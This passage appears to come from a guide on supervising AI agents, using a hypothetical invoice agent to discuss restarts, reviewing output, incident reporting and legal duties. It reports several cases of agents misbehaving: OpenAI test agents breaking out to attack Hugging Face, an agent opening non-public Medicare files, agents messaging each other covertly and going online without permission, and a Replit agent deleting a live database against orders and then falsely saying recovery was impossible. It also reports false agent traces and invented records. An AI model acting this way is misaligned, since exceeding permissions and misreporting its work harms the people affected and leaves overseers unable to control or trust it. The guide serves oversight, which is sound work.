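This sequence is sensible, but the evidence for it comes from OpenAI itself and includes neither a catch rate nor the dates of the pause. One of the "low-severity" misses was a command to kill every process the model could kill on its machine. It did no harm because it timed out, so its low severity seems partly due to luck. The day after the post, as Perez recounts, OpenAI disclosed that agents in an internal test of hacking ability, run with reduced safeguards, had broken out and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. This doesn't contradict the claim about the restored model, because the use and conditions were different, but it is a reason to clear an agent for one use at a time.

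Lawmakers have paid little attention to restarting AI systems after a stop. Perez surveyed 40 sets of rules and policies on AI and found binding requirements to stop in seven, none of which fully settled when operation may resume. He gives an improvised restart as an example of better practice. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models. The company couldn't sort users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. It restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July, after training a classifier to block the method of bypassing safeguards that had prompted the order.

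For the invoice agent, the firm could write the conditions down before it needs them:

1. Someone has accounted for everything the agent left behind, including the payment run, the helper's emails and any scheduled jobs.
2. Approvals from before the halt have expired.
3. The staff know what went wrong, or have taken away the type of task in which it happened.
4. The agent handles the invoices that went wrong correctly when the firm replays them in a test system.
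5. A named person who isn't behind on the payment run agrees to the restart, and the agent begins with a small batch that someone checks in full.

The fourth condition needs more than one replay. OpenAI notes that its model might not repeat the same misbehaviour each time, because of randomness and an imperfect reconstruction. If a fault shows up on half of all attempts at an invoice, an agent that still has it will pass a single replay half the time, but will pass five in a row about 3% of the time (0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03), assuming the attempts are independent.

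The fifth condition is stricter than the rule for stopping the agent. Any clerk may stop it, because an unnecessary stop usually delays work by a few hours, but only one or two people may restart it, and they will be under pressure to do so early. At ten minutes an invoice, 50 invoices a day take more than eight hours, so the firm needs roughly one full-time clerk who can still process them by hand while the agent is off.

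## Checking and challenging what an agent produces

A supervisor can stop an agent or undo its work only if she knows something is wrong, and she often finds out after the agent has finished. By then she has the output and the agent's account of how it produced it. For the forty chairs, the output is an entry on the payment list, and the account is the packet, in which the agent wrote that it had matched the invoice to a purchase order.

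The finance manager could proofread the packet for visible mistakes, such as a misspelled supplier name or a total that doesn't add up. The packet for the chairs would pass because it has no such mistakes. She could also ask the agent to explain itself. It would probably answer that the supplier matched and the total was close, which is true but comes from the same source as the mistake. Or she could challenge the packet, which means demanding evidence that the agent's own account does not supply. If she asked for the warehouse receipt for forty chairs, she would find that there isn't one.

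An explanation from the invoice agent would be weak evidence, like the agent's confession at PocketOS. Passi and Singh call such narration a poor and possibly harmful substitute for an audit. An explanation can still be a useful lead. If the agent says it found the order by searching for the supplier's name, the manager learns that the number didn't come from the invoice and knows which document to open next.

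### How 17 developers check their agents

Three Microsoft researchers interviewed 17 experienced software developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, published in June 2026. The developers described overseeing agents in four ways: they set limits and standing instructions before handing over a task, drafted plans with the agent and split large tasks into small ones, watched the agent run, and reviewed the result.

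The developers talked most about reviewing an agent's work afterwards and rarely watched it live. Most never chose to look at the agent's reasoning while it worked, and the few who did only glanced at it. The researchers think this is because the developers had split their work into such small tasks. On production software, an agent typically finished in a few dozen seconds to a minute, which left little to watch. Some developers also thought correcting an agent midway was a poor use of time. One found that a redirected agent "doesn't get back on track", so he stops it, rewrites his instructions and starts again.

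That leaves most of the checking for the end, where it is difficult for other reasons. The developers hadn't written the code, so they understood it only superficially, and one spent a long time working out how to make a change as small as a font size. When they asked the agent to fix something, they felt they had to review everything again in case it had altered other parts too. They coped by using four shortcuts:

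- They treated the plan as proof of what the agent had done. One developer reads the plan and the result, and says of the steps, "I don't care what it does in between."
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the output, the summary of changes and the agent's stated reasons for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One had released a feature in a programming language he had learned within the past month. He read every line, and the lines "looked legit".

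The researchers regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. That is fair, but each would let through the desk order or something like it. The invoice agent's plan was to match invoices to purchase orders and didn't mention picking a substitute. Tests find only the faults someone thought to test for. Skimming finds work that looks odd, and the packet for the chairs doesn't look odd. Trusting the agent on an unfamiliar subject removes the check where the reviewer is least likely to spot a mistake by chance.

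One developer gave the same task to two different agents and trusted the answer more when they agreed. This helps if the agents make different mistakes, but two agents that both search for an open order from the right supplier could both wrongly choose the order for the desks.

Some developers were stricter. One reads and approves every line that goes into a large system, because his colleagues rely on him to know what the code does when they make decisions. The sample is narrow. Twelve of the 17 worked for the same company as the researchers, all used agents at least weekly, and most gave their agents small tasks. People who leave an agent running for hours may have more reason to watch it, and a finance manager checking a payment list has no suite of tests to run.

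### What a trace is good for

Reading the whole trace would avoid the shortcuts, but it takes a long time. The 7,230-word log about presidents' birthplaces in *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) would take half an hour to read at 240 words a minute, and some messages in such logs are computer code. The five agents also got the answer wrong. Anyone with a list of birthplaces and a map could find the right answer, Braintree and Honolulu, in a few minutes.

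Checking whether an answer is wrong by reading a trace therefore takes a lot of work, and traces are more useful for finding out why it is wrong. Epperson and colleagues built a tool for this kind of diagnosis that lets a developer rewind the agents to an earlier message, edit it and see whether the result changes.

Most steps in a trace also don't help a user verify the answer. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined 1,177 steps that agents took on 96 web tasks and found that only about a quarter mattered for verification. The rest were page loading, dead ends and failed attempts. Their system picks out the web pages the agent relied on and reopens them with the agent's searches and filters still in place. If a user asked for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit and the agent searched somewhere else, the user can see the wrong location on the page and correct it there.

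In a test with 14 people, the system reduced the time and effort that checking took. Zhang and colleagues measured this on tasks that people completed correctly, so the result isn't evidence that people found more errors. The system also missed about 14% of the pages that human readers had marked as evidence, and it can't reopen a page that the agent never visited. In the case of the chairs, the agent never looked at the warehouse's records, which are what a checker would need to see.

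### Three studies of people checking an agent

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied how people check Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that works in a web browser and displays its plan, its actions and screenshots. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. Eight people took part in both the first and second studies.

In the first test, participants had the standard trace, ran three tasks at once, and could correct the agent or take over from it. Among completed attempts, the results were wrong for one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists, and ten of twelve calculations of what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them got the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using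 the official website but decided to trust it anyway.

The trace itself could be false. In the failed pizza order, it listed three items as added to the cart, but the cart held only two. The participant read the trace and believed it.

Next, the researchers compared three ways of summarising a finished task. A flowchart showed the agent's steps in order. A citation summary gave a short justification of the answer, with links to screenshots. A specification summary listed the agent's assumptions and the requirements for the answer, with each requirement ticked or unticked. With each design, participants judged three answers, two of which were wrong.

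| Summary | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable or resembled what they would have done. The developers had a similar habit of treating the plan as proof. The flowchart, which showed people the process, did worst. The comparison between designs is rough because each came with different tasks, and some may have been harder.

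For the last study, the researchers built the specification into the full trace, linked each requirement to the evidence for it, and tested this interface on 12 new people. Participants who caught a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface, compared with 271 with the standard trace. Correct verdicts rose only from 35 of 48 to 37 of 48. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either interface, and that the two extra correct verdicts came from no longer rejecting right answers. When participants missed an error, their confidence averaged 4.8 on a seven-point scale with the new interface, up from 3.6 with the standard trace. With so few people, all of these differences are uncertain, and the time saving could be due to chance.

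The researchers suspect that the green ticks beside the requirements added to the false confidence. They had added the ticks by hand from the agent's trace, including for requirements that the trace wrongly recorded as met. A tick therefore showed only that the agent had reported success, so reading the ticks isn't a challenge in the sense used here. Participants in both conditions could also open a browser, and many redid the task themselves. This may be why the interface made so little difference to how many errors they found.

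### One fly in place of the group

Comparing an answer with an independent source would have caught the error about the presidents, but it doesn't always catch a bad method. In the biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, scientists recorded the movements of fruit flies while a small light switched on and off. They asked an agent to compare the flies' speed with the light on and off. The laboratory's method is to average each fly's speed under each condition, then average those results across the group.

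The agent produced a tidy file with figures close enough to the known answer for the scientists to accept, and they initially believed it had succeeded. When they reviewed its method, they found that it had skipped the averages for individual flies and had in effect copied one fly's data to stand in for all the others. By chance, that fly's speeds were close to the group's average. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

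For example, suppose five flies speed up by 2, 5, 6, 7 and 10 millimetres per second when the light comes on. The average is 6. If the scientists accept anything between 5 and 7, an agent that reports the figure for one fly picked at random will pass 60% of the time. When it passes, a reviewer who looks only at the final figure can't tell it from an agent that averaged all five, and the same shortcut may give 2 or 10 next time.

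The scientists discovered the problem by reconstructing the procedure, but a narrower challenge, such as asking for each fly's average, would probably have worked too. If the agent had copied one fly's data, every row would have been the same. It often helps to ask for an intermediate result that only the right method has to produce.

The invoice agent could be right in the same way. Suppose the firm does owe the money for the chairs, under an order that the agent's search missed. Paying the supplier is then correct, and a manager who checks only the supplier and the amount will be satisfied. But the agent has matched the chair invoice to the desk order, so when the desk invoice arrives, it will have no open order to match, and the agent may look for another substitute.

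The scientists could compare the agent's answer with a known one because they were testing the agent. In ordinary work, people use an agent because they don't have the answer yet, so they may only be able to check its method.

### Why reviewers let errors through

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. According to the research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), it leads people to follow incorrect advice and to miss problems that the machine didn't flag. The manager would make both errors if she approved the payment for the chairs because the agent recommended it and overlooked the missing delivery because the packet didn't mention it.

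The effort required affects whether people correct an AI system's mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, and when they had a more favourable attitude towards AI. Tiredness and overload probably make people even less likely to correct mistakes. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises, found that people are especially prone to skip independent verification when under mental load.

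Intending to check an AI's work may not be much protection against its errors. Of the 16 people studied in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), 11 said they double-check an AI's calculations by hand, and 12 worried about missing errors they would have caught doing the work themselves. Yet half of them would defer to an AI's statistical recommendation over their own hunch. These are also self-reports, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that some participants believed they had checked thoroughly when they had missed something.

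Explanations can make people rely on a machine more, but *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that they reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easier than doing the task alone. A link to the warehouse receipt should therefore help the manager more than another paragraph about why the agent chose the desk order.

### A routine for a batch of invoices

Suppose the manager has to sign a payment run of 50 invoices. On 47 of them, the supplier quoted an order number. On the other three, including the one for the chairs, the agent found the order itself. She could review the batch in five steps:

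1. Form a view before reading the agent's recommendation.
2. Check that view against a record the agent didn't write.
3. Test the assumption that would do the most damage if it were false.
4. Open a random sample of the routine cases.
5. Write down the reason for accepting the work.

For each of the three invoices without an order number, she starts with the supplier's invoice alone. She notes what she expects to find if the firm owes the money, in this case an order for forty chairs and a receipt for their delivery. Then she opens the packet. The desk order contradicts her note, but if she had read the packet first, she might have taken it for the missing order. Software could enforce this sequence by hiding the recommendation until she has entered her own.

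This step has the most direct evidence. *Trusting the Tool* reports that asking people to decide before they see an AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance. That research covered AI-assisted decisions, so it may not apply as well to an agent's finished work, which involves many steps. Writing down expectations may also keep her standards from slipping. One person in the Magentic-UI studies asked for all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, received five of the six, and decided that was probably good enough. Accepting a similar omission in a list of payments would be more serious.

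Next, she looks for the order and the receipt in the purchasing and warehouse systems, rather than using the agent's copies or asking a second agent to read the same packet. The evidence for this step is indirect. The false pizza log shows why an agent's record isn't enough, and the experiment with 2,784 people suggests she will skip the check if it takes much effort, which is another reason to keep the purchasing and warehouse records one click away. Those records can also be wrong. A missing receipt may only mean the warehouse is behind with its paperwork, so it is a reason to ask before refusing the payment.

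To choose an assumption to test, she can start from her own definition of a valid invoice and ask what would have to be true for these payments to be right. The agent's list of assumptions is a weaker starting point, because an agent that never considered delivery is unlikely to list "the goods arrived." She might decide the riskiest assumption is that an order is the right one if it has the right supplier and nearly the right total. The payment software can test this for the whole batch by checking for order numbers missing from the supplier's invoice. This check flags all three invoices, even if their packets look perfect.

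The evidence for testing assumptions is mixed. Some participants in the Magentic-UI studies used the listed assumptions to find errors. The specification summary, which included those assumptions, did best of the three designs. But when the researchers added the same idea to the full trace, people caught no more wrong answers than before. None of these studies tested the version suggested here, in which the reviewer writes the assumptions herself.

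The 47 routine invoices are too many to examine closely, so she opens five, chosen at random. If she chose the ones that looked odd, she would leave out the tidy mistakes. Suppose two of the 47 are wrong and she recognises a wrong one whenever she opens it. The chance that her sample includes at least one is

1 − (42 × 41) / (47 × 46) ≈ 20%

The sample will therefore probably miss both errors today. But if the same fault causes errors in two invoices every day, she has a 68% chance of finding one within five working days and a 99% chance within twenty. If she recognises only half of the wrong invoices she opens, roughly the rate in the last Magentic-UI study, her chance of finding one is 10% on the first day and 89% within twenty. A small daily sample is therefore useful for discovering a lasting fault but does little to protect any one payment run. When she does find an error, she should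 open more of the batch before signing.

The argument for sampling is based on this arithmetic, not on experiments with people reviewing agents' work. It assumes that the fault lasts and that she checks the fifth packet as carefully as the first.

The final step, recording a reason, is reasonable but unproven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, so having to justify a decision might make people more careful. But participants in the last Magentic-UI study had to explain every verdict and still accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers. They wrote their explanations after deciding, and some wrote that the agent's plan seemed reasonable.

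Before accepting her signature, the firm could require her to give a reason that cites a record the agent didn't write. "The process looks fine" wouldn't be enough. She would have to write something like "The warehouse received forty chairs on 3 March, under the order number printed on the invoice," which she can't honestly write about these chairs. If a payment later turns out to be wrong, her note will also help the firm tell whether she skipped the check or relied on a mistaken warehouse record.

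## Noticing and reporting problems

If the finance manager refuses to pay for the forty chairs and tells nobody, she stops the mistake in only one payment run. The agent can make the same match next month, when a colleague is covering for her. The firm learns from the mistake only if she reports it to someone who can change the agent's limits.

A failure is anything an agent does that departs from what people wanted or allowed, whether or not anyone notices. A near miss is a failure that had no consequences, either because somebody caught it in time or by luck. An incident is a failure that did have consequences. The agent failed when it attached the chairs to the desk order. That failure is a near miss if the manager refuses the payment, and an incident if the bank sends the money. The agent did the same thing either way, so the firm can learn as much about it from the near miss as from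 the incident, without losing the money.

News of a failure can be delayed at three points. The detection delay runs from the event until someone notices it. The internal delay runs from then until a report reaches a person who can act on it. The notification delay runs from then until the people affected hear about it. Each delay needs its own remedy, because a better alarm shortens the detection delay but doesn't get a warning in a colleague's inbox read any sooner.

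### The Medicare statistics portal

On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), an agent that OpenAI was running internally opened non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, while researching government spending on medicines. OpenAI apologised on 28 September in its statement *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The company has found no evidence that the agent opened anyone's medical records, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which reproduces much of the statement.

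Nobody noticed the breach when it happened. OpenAI found it by going back through old test and training runs after the attack on Hugging Face in July. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and text messages tabled in Australia's parliament. Detection therefore took at most 54 days. The published timeline doesn't show when a reviewer first flagged the run or when OpenAI's leaders heard, so it is unclear how long the news took to reach them.

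The notification was delayed by at least 29 days. At 2:42 am on 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at its address for security tip-offs from the public. Staff found the email almost 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, rated its impact "low" and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September, and the public learned of it on 24 September, 97 days after it happened.

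Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained the company's part in the delay at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. He said staff saw the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts (KBC, *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*). They also waited to understand more of the facts, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). Kwon concluded that "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). OpenAI reported a later case in New South Wales within 48 hours.

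Some of the partial information was wrong. OpenAI's email of 10 September said its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, and a briefing for the Australian minister repeated this on 18 September. But OpenAI's statement ten days later lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. The Australian government also had to revise its account. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles first said that the agents' contacts with three other government sites appeared "entirely normal", as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported, but OpenAI later disclosed that one of those sites had returned operational logs. These corrections are a reason to mark early findings as provisional and to say when the next update will come. They don't justify waiting to report, since a month's wait hadn't prevented the error about credentials.

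### The attack on Hugging Face

Most of the delay before the Hugging Face attack occurred inside OpenAI. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in May, agents in training that were supposed to work separately began leaving messages for one another. Late that month, an internal team saw an agent doing this and agents using the internet without permission. Given what the team knew, this was a near miss, about six weeks before the attack.

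On 4 July, the agents used an internal software service so heavily that it stopped working. The leaders who handled the resulting security incident didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. Their team repaired the service, removed exposed credentials and let the tests of hacking ability resume. From 11 to 13 July, agents in those tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

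Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI had noticed anything. An OpenAI security alert on 19 July led investigators to the agents, and the next day the investigators connected them to the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI notified Hugging Face and announced its own involvement on 21 July.

| Delay | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | At most 54 days | About two weeks for the first messages, eight days for the attack |
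| Internal | Unknown | At least five weeks for the May warning, within a day for the July alert |
| Notification | At least 29 days | At most two days after the alert |

OpenAI responded quickly to the July alert, but by then someone in the company had known for about seven weeks, since late May, that agents were getting around their restrictions.

OpenAI already had software that monitors agents' written reasoning, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI improved the monitor using lessons from this investigation. AiNews reports that a similar monitor for OpenAI's internal programming agents caught every incident employees had reported and others they had missed, though this is also the company's own finding.

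To reduce the internal delay, OpenAI has written clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams respond and who can stop or restart a run. After the most severe alerts, it expects responders to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The finance manager could use the same rule for the invoice agent, since half an hour of uncertainty would do her little harm.

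### Why an agent's account can't be the record

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from the company Replit, and he described what happened on X. He had told the agent to change nothing, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. When he questioned it, the agent confirmed the deletion but wrote that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every earlier version. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

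The agent correctly reported the deletion but wrongly said the data couldn't be recovered, and it made both claims in the same tone. Anyone who copied its account into an incident report would have recorded a permanent loss, and might have started rebuilding the data by hand. Lemkin also said that the agent had earlier filled a database with some 4,000 invented people. Finding many records in a database therefore wouldn't have proved that the real ones were safe.

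People can check the agent's claims about missing data and recovery without relying on the agent. They can see what is missing by comparing the database with an export or a customer list that the agent never touched. They can see whether it is recoverable by asking the hosting company which backups exist and restoring one to a separate copy of the database. They can also put the agent's statement in the file, labelled as the agent's.

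### A report on a duplicate payment

A useful report lets a stranger reconstruct the failure. It gives the agent's assigned goal and permissions, what the agent did, what effect that had, who could have stopped it and where the trace is. It should also list what is still unknown and record when each event happened, so that the firm can measure its own delays. A report on the invoice agent might read as follows.

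| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Summary | The firm paid a supplier twice for one delivery of lamps. |
| Goal | Pay every valid invoice by its due date. |
| Permissions | Read orders and delivery records, email requests for documents, add entries to the payment list. No bank access. |
| Trace | Copied on 19 May, before anyone corrected the records, with both invoices and the agent's current instructions. |
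| Action | The supplier sent a reminder for invoice 4471, numbered 4471-R. The agent treated it as a new invoice, matched it to the same order and delivery, and listed it for payment. |
| Effect | $1,840 left the firm. The supplier has agreed to refund it but hasn't done so yet. |
| Who could have stopped it | The finance manager at sign-off (50 packets in the run, this one unopened). The payment software, which compares invoice numbers but not deliveries. |
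| Times | Manager signed the run on 12 May. A purchasing clerk noticed a credit on the supplier's statement at 10:10 on 19 May and reported it at 10:50. The firm called the supplier on 20 May. |
| Not yet known | Whether the agent has paid other reminders as new invoices. |
| Limit for now | A person reviews every invoice for a delivery the firm has already paid for. |

The detection delay here was seven days, the internal delay 40 minutes and the notification delay one day. The firm would gain most from noticing sooner, for instance by having the payment software compare deliveries every night. The row on who could have stopped the payment shows where a safeguard might go, but it doesn't establish who was at fault.

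The clerk shouldn't have to complete all this before reporting. If she knows only that the supplier has been paid twice, she can report that at 10:50 and leave the rest to the reviewer.

### Keeping the logs

Once somebody has stopped the agent, staff should copy the evidence before they repair anything. When OpenAI rebuilt its software service in July, the repair also cleared the agents' message board. The company could still reconstruct much of what the agents had written, but a firm with fewer records might have lost its best evidence. For the invoice agent, the copy should include the trace, the documents the agent read, its instructions and permissions at the time, and the model version. Staff should keep the copy in storage that the agent can't write to, and only the reviewers should be able to open it, because it contains suppliers' details and colleagues' emails.

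The firm also has to keep its ordinary logs for longer than it usually takes to discover a failure. OpenAI may have taken up to 54 days to find the Medicare breach, so a company that deleted its logs after 30 days could have had no record of it by then. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI's wider review now goes back to November 2025.

### Who reviews a report, and what changes

The reviewer should be someone other than the person who set up the agent or signed the payment, and should have the authority to change the agent's limits or be able to quickly reach someone who does. A deadline also helps, such as a first look within one working day, or immediately if the agent is still running.

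For the duplicate payment, the reviewer would first search the past year's payments for other deliveries that were paid for twice. If the search finds three more, all from reminders, the cause is probably the way the agent reads reminders. The firm can then have the payment software hold any second payment for a delivery until a person approves it, which works even if the agent keeps misreading reminders. The reviewer adds the two lamp invoices to the manager's test set and reduces any freedom the agent had earned on this type of invoice. The reviewer also tells the clerk what changed, because people who hear nothing back have little reason to report again.

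### Letting colleagues report

The people who notice an agent's mistakes often had no part in setting it up. A warehouse clerk who gets a strange email about forty chairs may not know which agent sent it or who is in charge of it. Every message from the agent should therefore name the agent's accountable owner, the person who answers for its work, and give an address that suppliers can also use to report problems. Somebody has to read messages to that address throughout the working day, because OpenAI's email to Services Australia waited a day and a half despite a daily sweep.

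Staff also need to know that they can report a concern without being sure of it. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), which covers AI safety concerns and retaliation, asks people who aren't sure whether something counts as misconduct to "tell us anyway". The policy dates from January, four months before a team at the company saw the message board, so a written invitation to report evidently doesn't ensure that a warning reaches the person who needs it.

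Aviation learned from a crash that airlines need to share safety warnings with each other. In December 1974, a TWA crew heading for Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood an approach clearance and flew into a Virginia mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. They reported it and United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's pilots.

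The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others report to the space agency NASA, which can't penalise them and removes their names before sharing what it learns. The aviation regulator generally doesn't use the reports to punish the people who file them, and a prompt report can spare a pilot the penalty for an unintentional violation. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

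Some evidence suggests that fear of blame keeps people from reporting problems. In a 1996 study of eight hospital nursing units, the organisational researcher Amy Edmondson found that the better-led, more open units had higher recorded rates of medication errors. She concluded that nurses in the other units were less willing to reveal mistakes. The study was small, and the finding is a correlation. In 2001, Denmark made air traffic controllers' reports confidential and free of penalty, and the number of reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900. But the same reform made reporting compulsory, so the increase can't be attributed to immunity alone.

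Like the nurse and the controller, the finance manager is well placed to explain how the mistake got past her and has the most to lose by doing so, because she signed the payment run that included the duplicate. The firm can promise not to discipline anyone who promptly reports an honest mistake, while still acting against people who hide one. It can also send reports to someone outside finance and keep the number of reports out of performance reviews. Without these protections, she may ask the supplier for a refund and not report the mistake, and the agent will pay the next reminder too.

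A low number of reports therefore says little about how often an agent fails. A firm with two independent ways of finding problems can make a rough estimate. Suppose staff report 8 failures in a month, an automatic check finds 20, and 4 appear on both lists. The check found half of the failures that staff reported. If it finds half of all failures, there were about 40:

8 × 20 / 4 = 40

The two lists together contain 24 failures, so about 16 went unnoticed. This estimate is too low if staff and software tend to notice the same obvious failures, as the testers and the automated check did in Anthropic's experiment.

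### Legal duties to report

Most of a deployer's duties today come from data protection and cybersecurity law. They can apply whether a person or an agent caused the problem.

| Law | Who must report | In effect from | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation | Organisations that decide how personal data is used, after a breach of that data | 25 May 2018 | 72 hours after becoming aware, unless a risk to people is unlikely. If the risk is high, they must also tell those people without undue delay |
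| EU NIS2 Directive | Mostly medium and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health, after a significant incident | 18 October 2024, through national laws | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72, final report within a month of that notice |
| US securities rules | Most listed companies, after a material cybersecurity incident | 18 December 2023 | Four business days after judging it material |
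| EU AI Act, duty on deployers | Deployers of high-risk systems, after a serious incident | 2 December 2027 at the earliest | Immediately, starting with the provider |

The duplicate payment would trigger none of these. But if the invoice agent emailed a self-employed supplier's bank details to a stranger, the firm might have to tell the data protection authority within 72 hours.

According to Fortune (2026), the AI Act separately requires builders of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office within 15 days, or within two for the most severe. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* explains that the code of practice OpenAI has signed allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. These deadlines start when the company becomes aware of the incident, so they limit only the delay after detection.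 The reports go to authorities, not to the public. Some misbehaviour, such as agents filling a dormant German wiki with their own posts, fits no reporting category.

AI companies told Australia's parliament that they could choose whether to notify, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The government plans to change this with a bill in 2027. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that a new regulator could penalise companies that don't "rapidly" report cybersecurity incidents. But the review behind the plan creates no duty and sets no start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). The proposals concern the companies that build AI, not the firms that use it.

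### Inspecting a supplier's records

A deployer can report only the problems it can see. Its logs may show that the invoice agent listed a payment twice, but the builder holds the record of which model version ran, what alerts it set off and whether other customers had the same problem. Services Australia had the same difficulty, though it wasn't a customer. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the agency's systems missed the breach and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why. After OpenAI emailed the agency, it had to search its own logs to check that OpenAI's agent had done no more than the company described. OpenAI had offered supporting evidence, but it did so as a courtesy.

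A right to inspect would make that courtesy an obligation. European data protection law sets a precedent by requiring companies that process personal data for a client to let the client audit them. Builders can reasonably object that their records contain trade secrets and other customers' data, and that a detailed account of a weakness could help an attacker. These objections justify narrowing the right. A deployer could get the complete records of its own agent's runs, while an independent examiner reviews anything that involves other customers and reports only what is relevant to the failure.

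Until the law provides this, a deployer has to negotiate it. The finance manager's firm could ask the builder to keep run records for at least a year, hand them over within two working days of a reported failure, and announce known faults that affect the firm's agent. The firm should give the builder a named contact and a telephone number, so that an overnight warning doesn't go to a general inbox.

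## Who is responsible, and what authority supervisors need

When a firm discovers that it has paid for the same lamps twice, somebody will ask who is responsible. This could mean who caused the second payment, who has to answer for it, or who had the power to prevent it, and each question may have a different answer.

The supplier's renumbered reminder, the agent's misreading of it and the finance manager's signature all helped cause the payment. Answering for it means explaining what happened, putting it right and accepting the consequences. An agent can't do that, so the firm has to choose a person. Whether someone could have prevented the payment depends on the information, time and authority they actually had. The manager could have refused it, but she hadn't opened that packet. Whoever maintains the payment software could have made it compare deliveries, which would have stopped the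 payment however busy she was.

A firm usually has to answer to outsiders for what its AI agents do. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument, which was in effect that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The firm with the invoice agent would have no more success telling a supplier that the agent was to blame. Deciding who is responsible within the firm is harder.

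### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails. Just as a car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, the person who takes the blame protects the system and the company behind it.

Few accidents are entirely one party's fault. In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. The operator, who sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary, had been looking at a show on her phone. American accident investigators named her inattention as the probable cause, but they also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation produces. Uber had earlier cut the crew of each car from two people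 to one. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

The safety driver had some power to prevent the death, so she wasn't simply a scapegoat. But Uber had designed a job in which a person watches a car drive itself correctly for hours, and it had removed the colleague who might have noticed her using her phone.

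The finance manager may have to answer for packets she has no time to check. Suppose a proper check takes ten minutes per packet and the firm gives her an hour to sign 50, so she can check only six. If one packet is wrong and nothing about it looks unusual, there is a 12% chance that it is among the six (6/50). The firm can fairly ask why she missed an error in a packet she checked, but disciplining her for an error in one of the other 44 would punish her for the firm's own decision to give her only an hour.

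### An experiment with ALEX-3

Supervisors can also take too little responsibility, and what a firm calls its agent may encourage this. Wiles and colleagues surveyed 1,261 managers in finance and human resources. Of these, 31% said their leaders present AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% worked at firms that list AI agents on an organisation chart or similar chart.

About a week later, 857 of them took part in an experiment, and the researchers kept the 813 who passed an attention check. Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing planted errors. Finance managers got budget documents, and human resources managers got job descriptions. One group read that an AI tool they used had produced the drafts. The other two read that the author was an employee who reported to them, either an AI called ALEX-3 or a human called Alex. The drafts were the same across the three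 groups.

Across all the managers, calling the author an AI employee instead of a tool had no statistically significant effect on any main outcome. But effects did appear among managers whose firms already list agents on an organization chart.

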